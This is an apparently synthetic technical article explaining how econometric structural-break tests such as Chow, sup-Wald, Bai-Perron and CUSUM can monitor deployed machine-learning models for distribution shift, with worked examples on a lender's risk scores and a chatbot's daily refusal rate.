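# Structural-break tests as monitors of deployed AI models

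## What a break test detects and what a deployed model records

A structural-break test checks statistically whether the process behind a data series changed at some date. Econometricians developed these tests because a regression that fits one period often forecasts badly in the next, when its coefficients have changed. Operators of machine-learning models have a similar worry, because a model stays fixed after training while its users, the economy and the software that feeds it keep changing. The model's outputs keep their usual form despite these changes. Operators already log numbers from their models every day, and running a break test on them takes very little computation. The meaning of an alarm depends on which numbers they log and what the test compares them with.

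### A break in a regression

Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, writes the standard model as a regression whose coefficients change at a date:

$$y_t = \beta_1' x_t + e_t \;\text{ for } t \le T_1, \qquad y_t = \beta_2' x_t + e_t \;\text{ for } t > T_1$$

Here $y_t$ is the quantity of interest at time $t$, $x_t$ holds the explanatory variables, $e_t$ is noise and $T_1$ is the break date. A partial break changes only some of the coefficients. The variance of the noise can also change while every coefficient stays the same. Hansen notes that such a break need not affect the forecasts, only the margins of error around them. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) extends the equation to any number of breaks at unknown dates and surveys retrospective tests, which an analyst applies once to a finished sample. An operator needs a monitoring procedure,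 a rule to apply each time a new observation comes in.

In the simplest case $x_t$ is 1, so the coefficient is the mean of the series and a break is a lasting change in that mean. Suppose a lender's model gives each loan applicant a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will default. Each evening the lender logs the average score of that day's applicants. For 200 days this average fluctuates around 12.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On day 201 the mean of the series rises to 12.4%, a step of 0.8 standard deviations, and stays there. The step is smaller than the usual day-to-day difference, so it would be hard to notice on a chart that week.

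### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem in terms of probability distributions. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed the competing terms and defined dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$. This distribution equals $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes the mix of cases that reach the model and $P(y \mid x)$ describes how outcomes depend on inputs.

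A change in only the mix of inputs is called covariate shift. In the paper's toy example, a single input is drawn from two bell curves centred at −2 and 2, which then move to −1 and 1, while the curve linking input to class stays the same. A model can still lose accuracy because more cases now lie near the boundary between the classes, where mistakes are most likely. A change in only the relation between input and outcome is called concept shift or, more often, concept drift. The lender would face this if applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's began to default more often, perhaps because their rents had risen and the application form doesn't include rent.

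Papers still define concept drift differently. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, count any change in $P(y \mid x)$ as concept drift, whereas Moreno-Torres and colleagues also required the distribution of inputs to stay the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both change, which they considered rarer than the others and too hard to solve. That rarity is hard to believe in lending, where a recession changes both who applies and how many repay. They also gave a separate name, prior probability shift, to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. If the sick go from 50% to 70% of patients and their symptoms stay the same, the overall mix of symptoms in the clinic still changes, so this shift also changes the inputs.

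Whether the inputs or their relation to the outcome tends to change depends on the kind of data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that in image recognition it is usually the inputs that change, because people keep labelling the same picture the same way. In tables of records, such as loan applications, the relation often changes because a relevant variable is missing from the table.

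In econometrics, Hansen separates a change in the coefficients from a change in the distribution of the explanatory variables, and warns that a break in the variables can distort a test meant for the coefficients. To test for a break in the relation between applicants and defaults, the lender needs data on defaults, which the daily average score doesn't contain. A break in that score is a break in the mean of the model's output, which depends on who applied that day and what the data feed recorded about them.

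### What an operator can log

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 57 of which come from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of monitoring tools. Operators record the input features, the model's predictions and, if they become available, the true outcomes, called labels. For language models, they also keep the full text of requests and responses. An operator can turn any of these records into a series to monitor by computing one number from it per day or per batch.

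| Monitored series | Needs labels | What can cause a break in it | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as the day's average income | No | A new mix of cases; a fault in the data feed | The relation between inputs and outcomes changes |
| Scores or predictions | No | Input changes that matter to the model; a new model version | The relation changes; input changes cancel out in the score |
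| Confidence of the predictions | No | More borderline or unfamiliar cases | The model makes confident mistakes |
| Errors | Yes | Any shift that alters accuracy, whether in inputs or relation | Losses in a small group vanish in the average |
| Language-model text: response length, refusal rate, a grader's marks | Only for some marks | New kinds of request; a changed model; a changed grader | Wrong answers keep their usual form |

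The monitors in the label-free rows cannot detect a change in outcomes alone, because a fixed model computes its score only from the inputs. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so do the distributions of the scores and confidence levels, however many borrowers stop paying. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) gives the general rule that without labels, only shifts involving a change in the inputs are detectable. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans from the American platform Lending Club, covering eleven years. He artificially corrupted the data and tracked four label-free series, measuring changes in part with the population stability index, which the credit industry uses to measure how far a histogram has moved from its reference. Corrupting the inputs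 raised the index by as much as 1.84 for features and 0.92 for scores, where the industry's rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. Changing only the outcomes left all four series exactly the same in every window. The design guaranteed this result, as Solozobov acknowledges, and a more sophisticated statistic computed from the same four series would also have shown no change.

A model's errors can reveal changes that its inputs and predictions miss, but measuring them requires labels, which often arrive late. Solozobov puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, where the lender has to see whether the loan runs to maturity. In practice, teams mostly monitor data they can collect without waiting for labels. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift and prediction drift were among the most commonly monitored properties, while concept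 drift was the least common, appearing in two of 94 sources. They also point out that prediction drift alone does not show that the predictions have got worse.

A break in the inputs also doesn't identify its cause. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a failed join between two database tables may have filled the activity counts with zeros while subscribers are as happy as before. The logged feature can look the same in both cases. Leest and colleagues tested a standard method that estimates a model's current performance by reweighting older, labelled cases to resemble the new inputs. Its estimate of the F1 score, an accuracy measure running from 0 to 1, was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join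 had failed. In the failed-join case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error of 0.09.

The lender's 0.8 is ambiguous in this way. Riskier people may be applying and the model scoring them correctly, or an income field may have started to arrive empty. A break test on the average score could not distinguish these cases.

### False alarms, power and delay

A false alarm is a report of a change when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that a test reports a change that has occurred. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alarm. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that operators of medical AI should state such error rates in advance, with separate tests for changes in the inputs, changes in the relation between inputs and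 outcomes, and loss of performance. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The three quantities trade off against one another, as the lender's example shows. Suppose the days are independent and their averages follow a bell curve. A crude rule sounds an alarm on any day when the average score is more than two standard deviations above the old level (above 13.0% here). With no change, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 44 days. After the rise, it takes about nine days, on average, to sound an alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations lengthens the gap between false alarms to about two years, but it also lengthens the average delay to 72 days. Pooling the days works better because chance moves a ten-day average much less than a single day's figure.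 The lender's step is two and a half times the standard deviation of such an average. Break tests make use of this, but they require waiting for the days to accumulate.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every evening for 200 evenings, will produce ten false alarms on average, so a monitoring procedure has to control the false-alarm rate over the whole run. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents such a procedure for tracking a model's risk, a measure of how serious its mistakes are.

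A break test can also correctly detect a change that doesn't matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered operationally. With enough data, a break test will detect even a very small change, because its null hypothesis is no change at all. Dolin and colleagues' performance test avoids this by including a tolerance in the hypothesis, so that only a loss beyond the tolerance counts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise aims to detect only shifts that degrade performance excessively. Both approaches need some information about outcomes, which the lender's score series doesn't contain.

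### The reference period is not the training set

A break test compares recent data with a reference period, an earlier stretch of the same series that the operator takes to be stable. It does not use the training data, so it looks for what Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* calls "drift", a change in production data over time. The documentation offers drift detection for cases where the training data are no longer available, and uses "skew" for a difference between production data and the training data. In the newer version of Model Monitoring, the user can choose either the training data or earlier production data as the baseline, according to Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*.

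A model can therefore work outside its training conditions throughout its deployment without producing a break. If the lender trained its model on salaried borrowers but, from launch day, took applications from a broker who deals mainly with the self-employed, the scores could be as inaccurate on day 1 as on day 200. The series would be steady, so even a more sensitive test would find no break. Comparing the inputs with the training data would show the mismatch at once, provided somebody had kept the inputs. A test can also signal a break when the model is improving. If the lender drops the broker in the second year, the applicants come to resemble the training data more closely, which makes the scores more accurate but also shifts their average and triggers the test.

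A break test requires only that the reference period be stable, so an operator who wants its alarms to mean "outside training conditions" has to establish separately that the reference period was within those conditions. Some methods close this gap by requiring more of the reference data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* starts from conditions in which the model is already known to perform satisfactorily, and Leest and colleagues use labeled data from either a held-out test set or an earlier period of acceptable performance.

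References also become outdated. Solozobov kept his reference fixed for the whole evaluation, and in the later windows ordinary drift in the loan market pushed his combined severity score to its ceiling whether or not he had introduced any damage. Moving the reference forward every few months would fix this, but the reference would then include any slow deterioration, which would count as normal.

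The lender's case is comparatively easy, assuming that its 200 days are a good reference, stable and close to the training data, and that the rise on day 201 is real, sudden and permanent. From then on, the lender keeps approving loans every day on scores that may be wrong, and the labels needed to check them are at least a year away. Can a test detect the rise soon enough for the lender to act?

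## Theory: tests applied to a finished sample

Econometricians began with an easier problem than the lender's. They had a finished sample, such as forty years of quarterly output figures, and wanted to find out whether a single regression described all of it. They didn't have to act on the answer immediately. Their earliest test requires the analyst to name the date of the suspected change. Later tests estimate the date from the data, and still later ones estimate several dates. An operator can run any of these tests on stored logs.

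### A break at a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, considered an economist who has estimated a regression and then obtains further observations. Do they belong to the same regression? If there are enough of them, the economist can fit one regression to the whole sample, then fit separate regressions to the data before and after the date in question, and compare the errors. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one. The test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

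$$F(T_1) = \frac{\big(SSE - SSE(T_1)\big)/k}{SSE(T_1)/(n-2k)}$$

$T_1$ is the last observation before the suspected break, $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of coefficients in each regression. $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors of the single regression, and $SSE(T_1)$ is the total for the two separate regressions. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. If there was no break, and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, the statistic follows an F distribution with $k$ and $n-2k$ degrees of freedom.

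Suppose the operator of a customer-support chatbot installs a software update overnight. In the five days before it, the chatbot refused 2.1, 1.6, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.0% of requests. In the five days after it, the figures were 2.7, 2.3, 2.9, 2.2 and 2.4%. The regression contains only a constant, so $k = 1$ and each fitted value is simply a mean: 2.25 for all ten days, 2.0 before the update and 2.5 after it. The squared errors around the single mean add up to 1.305. Around the separate means they add up to 0.34 in each half, or 0.68 together. This gives

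$$F(5) = \frac{(1.305 - 0.68)/1}{0.68/8} = 7.35$$

If there were no break, the statistic would exceed the critical value of 5.32 in 5% of samples. The statistic here is 7.35, so the test rejects the hypothesis of no break at the 5% level.

The Chow test suits events with a recorded date, such as a software update, a new data supplier or a launch in another country. The date must be chosen without looking at the series. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that it slowed output in many countries because they have seen the slowdown in the data, so testing for a break at 1974 on the same data isn't fair. An operator who picks the date by looking for a jump on a dashboard makes the same mistake.

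Even when the test date comes from the release log, a significant result doesn't prove that the release caused the change. Boldea and Hall (2025) point out in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date. If the chatbot's refusals had risen two days before the update because a news story brought in unusual requests, the test could still have been significant, and the operator would have wrongly blamed the update. An operator who tests every fortnightly update at the 5% level should also expect slightly more than one false alarm a year.

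The F test pools the noise from both periods. Hansen's lecture slides recommend the Wald statistic instead, which can estimate the noise separately before and after the date. For a change in a mean it is

$$W(T_1) = \frac{(\bar y_1 - \bar y_2)^2}{s_1^2/T_1 + s_2^2/(n-T_1)}$$

where $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are the two means and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ the two sample variances. In the chatbot example the variances happen to be equal, and $W$ is also 7.35.

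Splitting the sample becomes impossible when the regression has six coefficients and only four days have passed since the update. Chow's predictive version needs no second regression. The analyst fits the regression to the first $n_1$ observations, with squared errors $SSE_1$, then fits it again with the $m$ new observations included, and measures how much worse the fit becomes:

$$F_{pred} = \frac{(SSE - SSE_1)/m}{SSE_1/(n_1-k)}$$

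With no break, this statistic follows an F distribution with $m$ and $n_1-k$ degrees of freedom. For a single new observation, the test amounts to checking whether it lies inside the usual prediction interval. Five days of chatbot data give a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. The rate on the first day after the update, 2.7%, lies inside this interval, so the test does not detect the rise. The lender's crude rule of alarming at two standard deviations is close to a one-sided version of this test.

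According to Hansen's 1992 paper, Chow expected the predictive test to be less powerful than the split-sample test when there are more new observations than coefficients. The predictive test also depends heavily on the errors being normal, because one or two new observations are too few to average out the effect of non-normal errors.

### A break at an unknown date

The lender knows of no change on day 201, when the average score rose, so it has no event to test. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every candidate date and taking the largest. The chatbot series has seven candidate dates if each side of the break must contain at least two days. The F statistics for a break after days 2 to 8 are 3.54, 1.46, 3.75, 7.35, 2.05, 2.07 and 0.04, so the search picks day 5, the true date of the update.

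It is hard to judge whether 7.35 is large, because the largest of seven statistics will usually be higher than one chosen in advance, even when nothing has changed. Quandt's proposal saw little use for three decades because nobody had worked out how high the maximum tends to be. Andrews (1993) supplied a general theory and tables of critical values in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. The statistic is now called sup-Wald, where "sup" is short for supremum, or maximum.

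Ordinary test theory fails here because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. In a stable series, no candidate date is the true one, and the search simply finds wherever the noise looks most like a change. For one coefficient and a long stable series, Andrews's limiting distribution is that of

$$\sup_{\pi \le \lambda \le 1-\pi} \frac{\big(B(\lambda) - \lambda B(1)\big)^2}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

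where $\lambda$ is the candidate date as a fraction of the sample, $\pi$ is the fraction left out at each end, and $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The numerator measures how far the running total of the noise has strayed from a straight line. In a correction published under the same title, Andrews (2003) recomputed the critical values with ten times as many simulations. With one coefficient and 15% left out at each end, the 5% critical value is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for a Wald test at a date fixed in advance. An analyst who searched a long, stable series and still used 3.84 would report a break about 40% of the time.

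The chatbot's 7.35 is therefore significant only if the operator knew the date of the update beforehand instead of finding it by searching. The threshold for a searched date was derived for long series, and an accurate threshold for only ten days would probably be even higher. An operator who keeps a good log of releases and data changes can detect smaller breaks than one who has to search for the date.

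Leaving out the ends is called trimming. It removes dates from the list of candidates, but the observations stay in the sample and help to estimate the means. Trimming is needed partly because there are too few observations near the ends to estimate the coefficients on both sides, as the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command notes. The denominator in the formula above also shrinks towards zero at both ends, so without trimming the critical value would grow without limit. Andrews recommends trimming 15% at each end by default. Trimming 25% lowers the critical value for one coefficient to 7.87, and trimming only 5% raises it to 9.71, so searching more of the sample makes the test less sensitive to a break in the middle. The test is weak in the last 15% of the log, which is the part that matters most for a deployed model.

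Analysts can also combine the statistics in other ways, such as averaging them over all candidate dates, and the choice can change the result. One example in Stata's manual is a regression of the US federal funds rate on its previous value and inflation, with 222 quarters of data from 1955 to 2010. The sup-Wald statistic is 14.20, with a p-value of 0.044 and an estimated break at the end of 1980. The average version has a p-value of 0.147. According to the manual, sup tests have much less power than average and exponential ones (the exponential version gives extra weight to the highest statistics). Casini and Perron disagree and recommend either the sup or the exponential test, citing an efficiency comparison in which those two did equally well and the average did worse. The case for averaging rests on theory for very small breaks, but operators usually worry more about sizeable ones, which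 favours the sup and exponential versions.

The lender's rise is easy to find in retrospect. With 200 days of data before the break and 100 after it, the Wald statistic at the true date will be about 43, five times the critical value. Dating the rise is harder. A formula by the econometrician Jushan Bai, given in Hansen's slides, puts the 95% confidence interval for the date of a change in a mean at the estimated date plus or minus $11\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations, where $\delta$ is the size of the step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The lender's step of 0.8 standard deviations gives about 17 days either side. More data will barely narrow this interval, because only days close to the break contain information about its date. That leaves about five weeks in which to look for a cause, a period that could easily contain several releases.

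Hansen reports an objection by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller that Bai's confidence intervals for the date of a break contain the true date too rarely when the break is small or moderate. For a possible break in US GDP growth, Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while Elliott and Müller's method gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, the end of the sample.

### Several breaks

A year of logs may contain several changes, and a test for one break can miss them when they cancel out. Suppose an operator counts a model's errors each week and gets 4, 6, 5, 11, 13, 12, 6 and 4. A fault seems to have begun in week 4 and ended after week 6. If each segment must have at least two weeks, the best single break comes after week 3, but the later segment mixes high and low counts, and the F statistic is only 3.06. Splitting the series into three segments, after weeks 3 and 6, fits the data far better.

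Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended both the estimation and the tests to any number of breaks at unknown dates. Their estimator chooses the dates that minimize the total squared error across all segments. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. Five breaks, for example, can be placed in 365 days in more than 50 billion ways. But those combinations all draw on the same 66,795 possible segments, and the analyst needs to fit each segment only once.

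Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, use dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Suppose the best division of the first $n$ observations has its last break after observation $j$. The division of the first $j$ observations must then also be the best available, since a better one would improve the whole. Kim and Qu (2026), in *Rbreak*, a guide to a new software package, set out the recursion. In slightly simplified notation it is

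$$S_r(n) = \min_{rh \,\le\, j \,\le\, n-h} \big[\, S_{r-1}(j) + C(j+1,\,n) \,\big]$$

$S_r(n)$ is the smallest total squared error for the first $n$ observations with $r$ breaks, $C(i,j)$ is the squared error of a single segment from observation $i$ to observation $j$, and $h$ is the minimum segment length. With no breaks, $S_0(j) = C(1,j)$.

For the eight weekly error counts, with two breaks and $h = 2$, the programme first computes $C$ for all 28 segments of at least two weeks. For example, weeks 1 to 3 (4, 6 and 5) have a mean of 5 and a squared error of 2, while weeks 3 and 4 (5 and 11) have a squared error of 18. It then finds the best single break within the first four, five and six weeks, and uses these results to place the second break.

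| Step | Squared error for each possible position of the last break | Best |
|---|---|---|
| One break in weeks 1–4 | After week 2: 2 + 18 = 20 | 20, after week 2 |
| One break in weeks 1–5 | After week 2: 2 + 34.7 = 36.7; after week 3: 2 + 2 = 4 | 4, after week 3 |
| One break in weeks 1–6 | After week 2: 2 + 38.8 = 40.8; after week 3: 2 + 2 = 4; after week 4: 29 + 0.5 = 29.5 | 4, after week 3 |
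| Two breaks in weeks 1–8 | After week 4: 20 + 58.8 = 78.8; after week 5: 4 + 34.7 = 38.7; after week 6: 4 + 2 = 6 | 6, after week 6 |

In the last row, the first number in each sum comes from the stored results above it, so the programme doesn't have to recalculate how to divide the first six weeks when it places the second break. It finds the breaks in reverse order. The second comes after week 6, and the best division of the first six weeks has its break after week 3. The three segments have means of 5, 12 and 5. Bai and Perron put the work at no more than order $T^2$ least-squares operations for a series of length $T$, whatever the number of breaks. Boldea and Hall give order $T^3$ for the tests, which is still only about 49 million operations for a year of daily data.

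The programme will find a best pair of break dates even in pure noise, so finding one doesn't show that any break exists. Bai and Perron's first test compares no breaks with a fixed number $k$, using the largest F statistic over all admissible sets of $k$ dates. In the error series, the statistic for two breaks is 38.3, against their 5% critical value of 8.78 for one coefficient and segments of at least 5% of the sample. Eight observations are far too few to take that threshold literally, but 38.3 is much larger than the statistic for one break, which is 3.06.

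An operator reviewing a year of logs rarely knows how many breaks to test for. Bai and Perron proposed double maximum tests for this case. These tests take the largest statistic over every set of break dates and every number of breaks up to a limit, usually five. A weighted version rescales the statistics so that each number of breaks has the same chance of causing a false alarm.

The analyst then counts the breaks by testing $l$ breaks against $l+1$. The procedure fixes the $l$ dates already found, searches each of the $l+1$ segments for one more break, and keeps the largest result. The critical value rises with the number of segments searched, from 9.63 for the first break to 11.14 for the second and 12.16 for the third (Bai and Perron estimated the 9.63 by simulation, and Andrews later put the same quantity at 9.71). The analyst stops at the first test that finds no further break. Casini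 and Perron warn against applying this sequence mechanically from zero breaks, because it often stops too early. It would do so on the weekly errors, where the first test gives only 3.06. Casini and Perron advise starting with a double maximum test and, if it finds a break, running the sequence from some number above zero.

If the operator repaired the fault in week 7 by going back to the previous version of the model, the first and third segments should have the same mean. Kim and Qu's package lets the analyst impose such restrictions, following a method by Perron and Qu. Casini and Perron report that valid restrictions give much more powerful tests. An invalid restriction would hide an incomplete repair.

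Tests for several breaks set a minimum segment length, which plays the same role as trimming in tests for a single break. Boldea and Hall give 15% of the sample as the usual choice, which allows at most five breaks. In a year of daily logs, each segment must then last at least 55 days. A two-week fault in a data feed, however severe, cannot appear as its own segment and will at most distort the segments around it. Lowering the minimum to 5%, as in Bai and Perron's original tables, reduces it to 19 days. For breaks that lie close together or near the edge of the sample, Boldea and Hall suggest penalised methods such as the adaptive lasso, which add a penalty for each change in the coefficients and need no fixed gap between breaks.

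Bai and Perron's method suits a review of past logs. It can show how many distinct periods a model has gone through and roughly when each began, and the operator can compare those dates with the release history. It can also help find a stable reference period. However, its thresholds, like those of the other tests for finished samples, are not valid if the operator reruns the test every evening.

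### Assumptions and current practice

The critical values are valid only under conditions on the errors and on the regressors, the explanatory variables in the regression.

| Test | Errors | Regressors |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's F test, both versions | Independent and normal, with the same variance throughout | Any, provided that they don't include past outcomes; their distribution may change at the date |
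| Sup-Wald test | No lasting change in variance; dependence between observations requires a corrected variance estimate | Same distribution throughout; no trends |
| Bai–Perron, no break against some | As for sup-Wald; no dependence at all if the regressors include past outcomes | Same distribution throughout; no trends |
| Bai–Perron, $l$ against $l+1$ breaks | May differ from one segment to the next | May differ from one segment to the next; no trends |

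A series such as the refusal rate has only a constant as its regressor, so it automatically meets the conditions in the right-hand column, but its variance may still change. If half the chatbot's users leave, each day's refusal rate is averaged over fewer requests and fluctuates more, even if the model has not changed.

The requirement that regressors be stable matters more to the lender, who can regress defaults on applicants' incomes and debts once the defaults are known. The standard sup-Wald critical values assume that the mix of applicants doesn't change, so a change in the mix alone may make the test reject.

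The analyst can instead estimate critical values by simulation. In the wild bootstrap that Boldea and Hall recommend, the analyst fits the regression with no break and keeps the errors. Each error is multiplied by a random number with mean zero and variance one, such as plus or minus one with equal probability. The analyst adds the results back to the fitted values and computes the test statistic on this artificial series. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows how large the statistic tends to be when there is no break but the regressors and the noise vary as they did in the real data. Boldea and Hall advise using the bootstrap even when tabulated critical values are available, because it was more accurate in simulations with samples of realistic size.

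Hansen's slides give an example in which tabulated and bootstrap p-values differ. A regression for US GDP growth with seven coefficients, on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, gave a sup-Wald statistic of 27. This exceeds the tabulated 1% critical value of 26.72, and the tabulated p-value was 0.008. A bootstrap that kept the original regressors gave a p-value of 0.106. According to Hansen, the tabulated values produce far too many rejections in small samples, and the bootstrap also protects against changes in the regressors. A test for a break in the variance of the same series was significant by both methods, with an estimated date in 1983, so the bootstrap can still detect a break.

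To count breaks, Boldea and Hall advise allowing for up to five and running each test in the sequence at the 1% level, which keeps the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure to at most 5%. They also recommend estimating the noise in the sup-Wald statistic from the regression without a break, because short segments near the edges give unreliable estimates. But a real break inflates the errors of that regression, a drawback they don't discuss. In the chatbot example, estimating the noise from all ten days around a single mean lowers the Wald statistic from 7.35 to 4.31. Casini and Perron warn about this problem in the related Lagrange multiplier tests, whose power can fall towards zero as the break gets larger. An operator who fears large breaks more than false alarms has reason to compute the statistic both ways.

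Boldea and Hall know of no proof that the bootstrap works for multiple breaks when each day's error depends on the previous day's. They conjecture that resampling blocks of consecutive errors would solve the problem, and advise using the F statistic with this method because the corrected variance that the Wald statistic needs is very imprecise in short segments. Another option is to choose the number of breaks with an information criterion, which weighs the improvement in fit against a penalty for each additional break. In simulations that Boldea and Hall cite, versions with a heavier penalty did better than the sequential sup-Wald test when errors were dependent, although nobody has proved that these versions find the right number of breaks in that case.

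## Theory and simulation: power when few observations follow the break

The lender can easily detect the rise with 100 days of data after it. To act on the rise, though, the lender has to detect it much sooner, when the post-shift sample (the observations collected since the break date) covers only a few days. The power of a test for a shift in the mean then depends on the size of the shift and the lengths of the reference period and the post-shift sample.

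### A shift at a known date

Let the reference period have $n_1$ days and the post-shift sample $m$ days. The days are independent, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the mean moves by $\delta$ standard deviations. The average of the reference period has variance $\sigma^2/n_1$ and the average of the later days has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives a normal variable with variance 1 and mean

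$$\theta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/m}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when this variable lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. Its power is therefore

$$\Phi(\theta - 1.96) + \Phi(-\theta - 1.96)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The second term is the chance of an alarm in the wrong direction, which is negligible unless $\theta$ is small. For 80% power, $\theta$ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Solving for $m$ gives the number of days that the operator has to wait:

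$$m = \frac{1}{\delta^2/7.85 - 1/n_1}$$

| Shift, in standard deviations | 100 reference days | 200 reference days | 1,000 reference days | Unlimited reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | About 10,400 | 245 | 197 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

A long reference period hardly helps to detect the larger shifts, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few days after the break. But for a shift of 0.2, an operator with fewer than 197 reference days knows the old mean too imprecisely to reach 80% power, however many days of data follow the break.

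The lender's step is 0.8 standard deviations. If the lender tests the latest 200 days on day 220, 180 of them come before the rise and 20 after it. $\theta$ is then 3.39 and the power is 92%, assuming the lender knows which date to test for the break. If the lender instead compares the days after the rise with all 200 days before it, the power is 13% after one day, 42% after five, 69% after ten and 82% after 14. Each figure assumes a single test on that day and independent days. If each day's noise carried over half of the previous day's, the lender would need roughly three times as many days for the same power.

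Simulations by McCracken (2012) in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* agree closely with this formula. He generated samples of 200 observations from a regression whose intercept rose by one standard deviation of the noise near the end, and applied a Chow test to each. He split the sample at the true break date in one set of tests and after observation 170, at 85% of the sample, in another.

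| Observations after the break | Power by the formula | Simulated, split at the true date | Simulated, split after observation 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 87% | 86% | 42% |
| 6 | 67% | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 29% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 16% | 7% |

The last column shows how much power the test loses when it splits the data at the wrong date. With ten observations after the break, the 30 observations after the split include 20 from before the change, which reduce the measured shift to a third of its true size. The test loses half its power, even though the operator was right that something had changed recently.

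### A late break at an unknown date

The lender has no event on day 201 that would give it a break date to test, so it can't achieve the 92%. Otto and Breitung (2021), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated almost the same case with tests that don't require the break date. Their series had 200 independent normal observations, and the mean rose by 0.8 standard deviations at a chosen point. They ran each test once on the complete sample, at the 5% level, and repeated the simulation 100,000 times. The latest break they tried left 21 observations from the new process, one more than the lender has on day 220.

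| Test | False alarms, no break | Power, break at 60% of the sample | Power, break at 90% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward CUSUM | 4.2% | 72.5% | 5.8% |
| Sup-Wald, 15% trimming | 4.6% | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| Backward CUSUM | 4.3% | 99.9% | 56.4% |

The forward CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") is a classic method from 1975. At each observation the analyst predicts the value from the average of all the earlier ones and records the error, slightly rescaled so that every error has the same variance. The analyst then adds up these errors from the start of the sample. In a stable series they tend to cancel out, while after a rise in the mean they are positive on average and the sum climbs. The test reports a break if, at any observation $t$, the sum is larger in absolute value than

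$$0.947\,\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\Big(1 + \frac{2t}{T}\Big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the sample.

By the last of 200 observations, this boundary has risen to about $40\sigma$. The 21 shifted observations add only about $16\sigma$ to the sum, and the noise accumulated over the whole sample has a standard deviation of about $14\sigma$. The sum will therefore rarely reach the boundary, which explains why the power of 5.8% is barely above the false-alarm rate. When the break came early, at 10% of the sample, the test's power was 73.6%, the highest of the three.

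For the backward CUSUM test, Otto and Breitung sum the same errors from the last observation back to the first, so the sum includes the shifted observations before any of the old ones. The boundary also starts low at the recent end. For the last 21 errors it is about $16\sigma$, roughly what the break contributes, and the noise in that shorter sum has a standard deviation of only $4.6\sigma$. That sum therefore has about an even chance of crossing the boundary. Sums from other starting points can also cross it, and the test's simulated power was 56.4%.

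If the operator knew the break date, the sum of those 21 errors would only have to reach about $9\sigma$ ($1.96\sqrt{21}\,\sigma$) to signal a break. The threshold for the backward test is $16\sigma$ because the test checks every starting point and the false-alarm rate for the whole search must stay at 5%. The higher threshold accounts for the drop in power from about 92% to 56%.

The sup-Wald test loses power here because searching for the break date requires a higher critical value (8.68) and because trimming excludes the true date. With 15% trimming, the search ends after observation 170, but the break comes after observation 179. The nearest candidate date groups nine old observations with the 21 shifted ones, which reduces the apparent step from 0.8 to 0.56 standard deviations. The normal approximation gives a power of about 45% at that date, and the simulated power was 46.9%. If the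 true date were among the candidates, the approximation would give about 70% at that date with the same critical value. Trimming only 5% would include the true date but raise the critical value to 9.71, for an approximate power of 64%.

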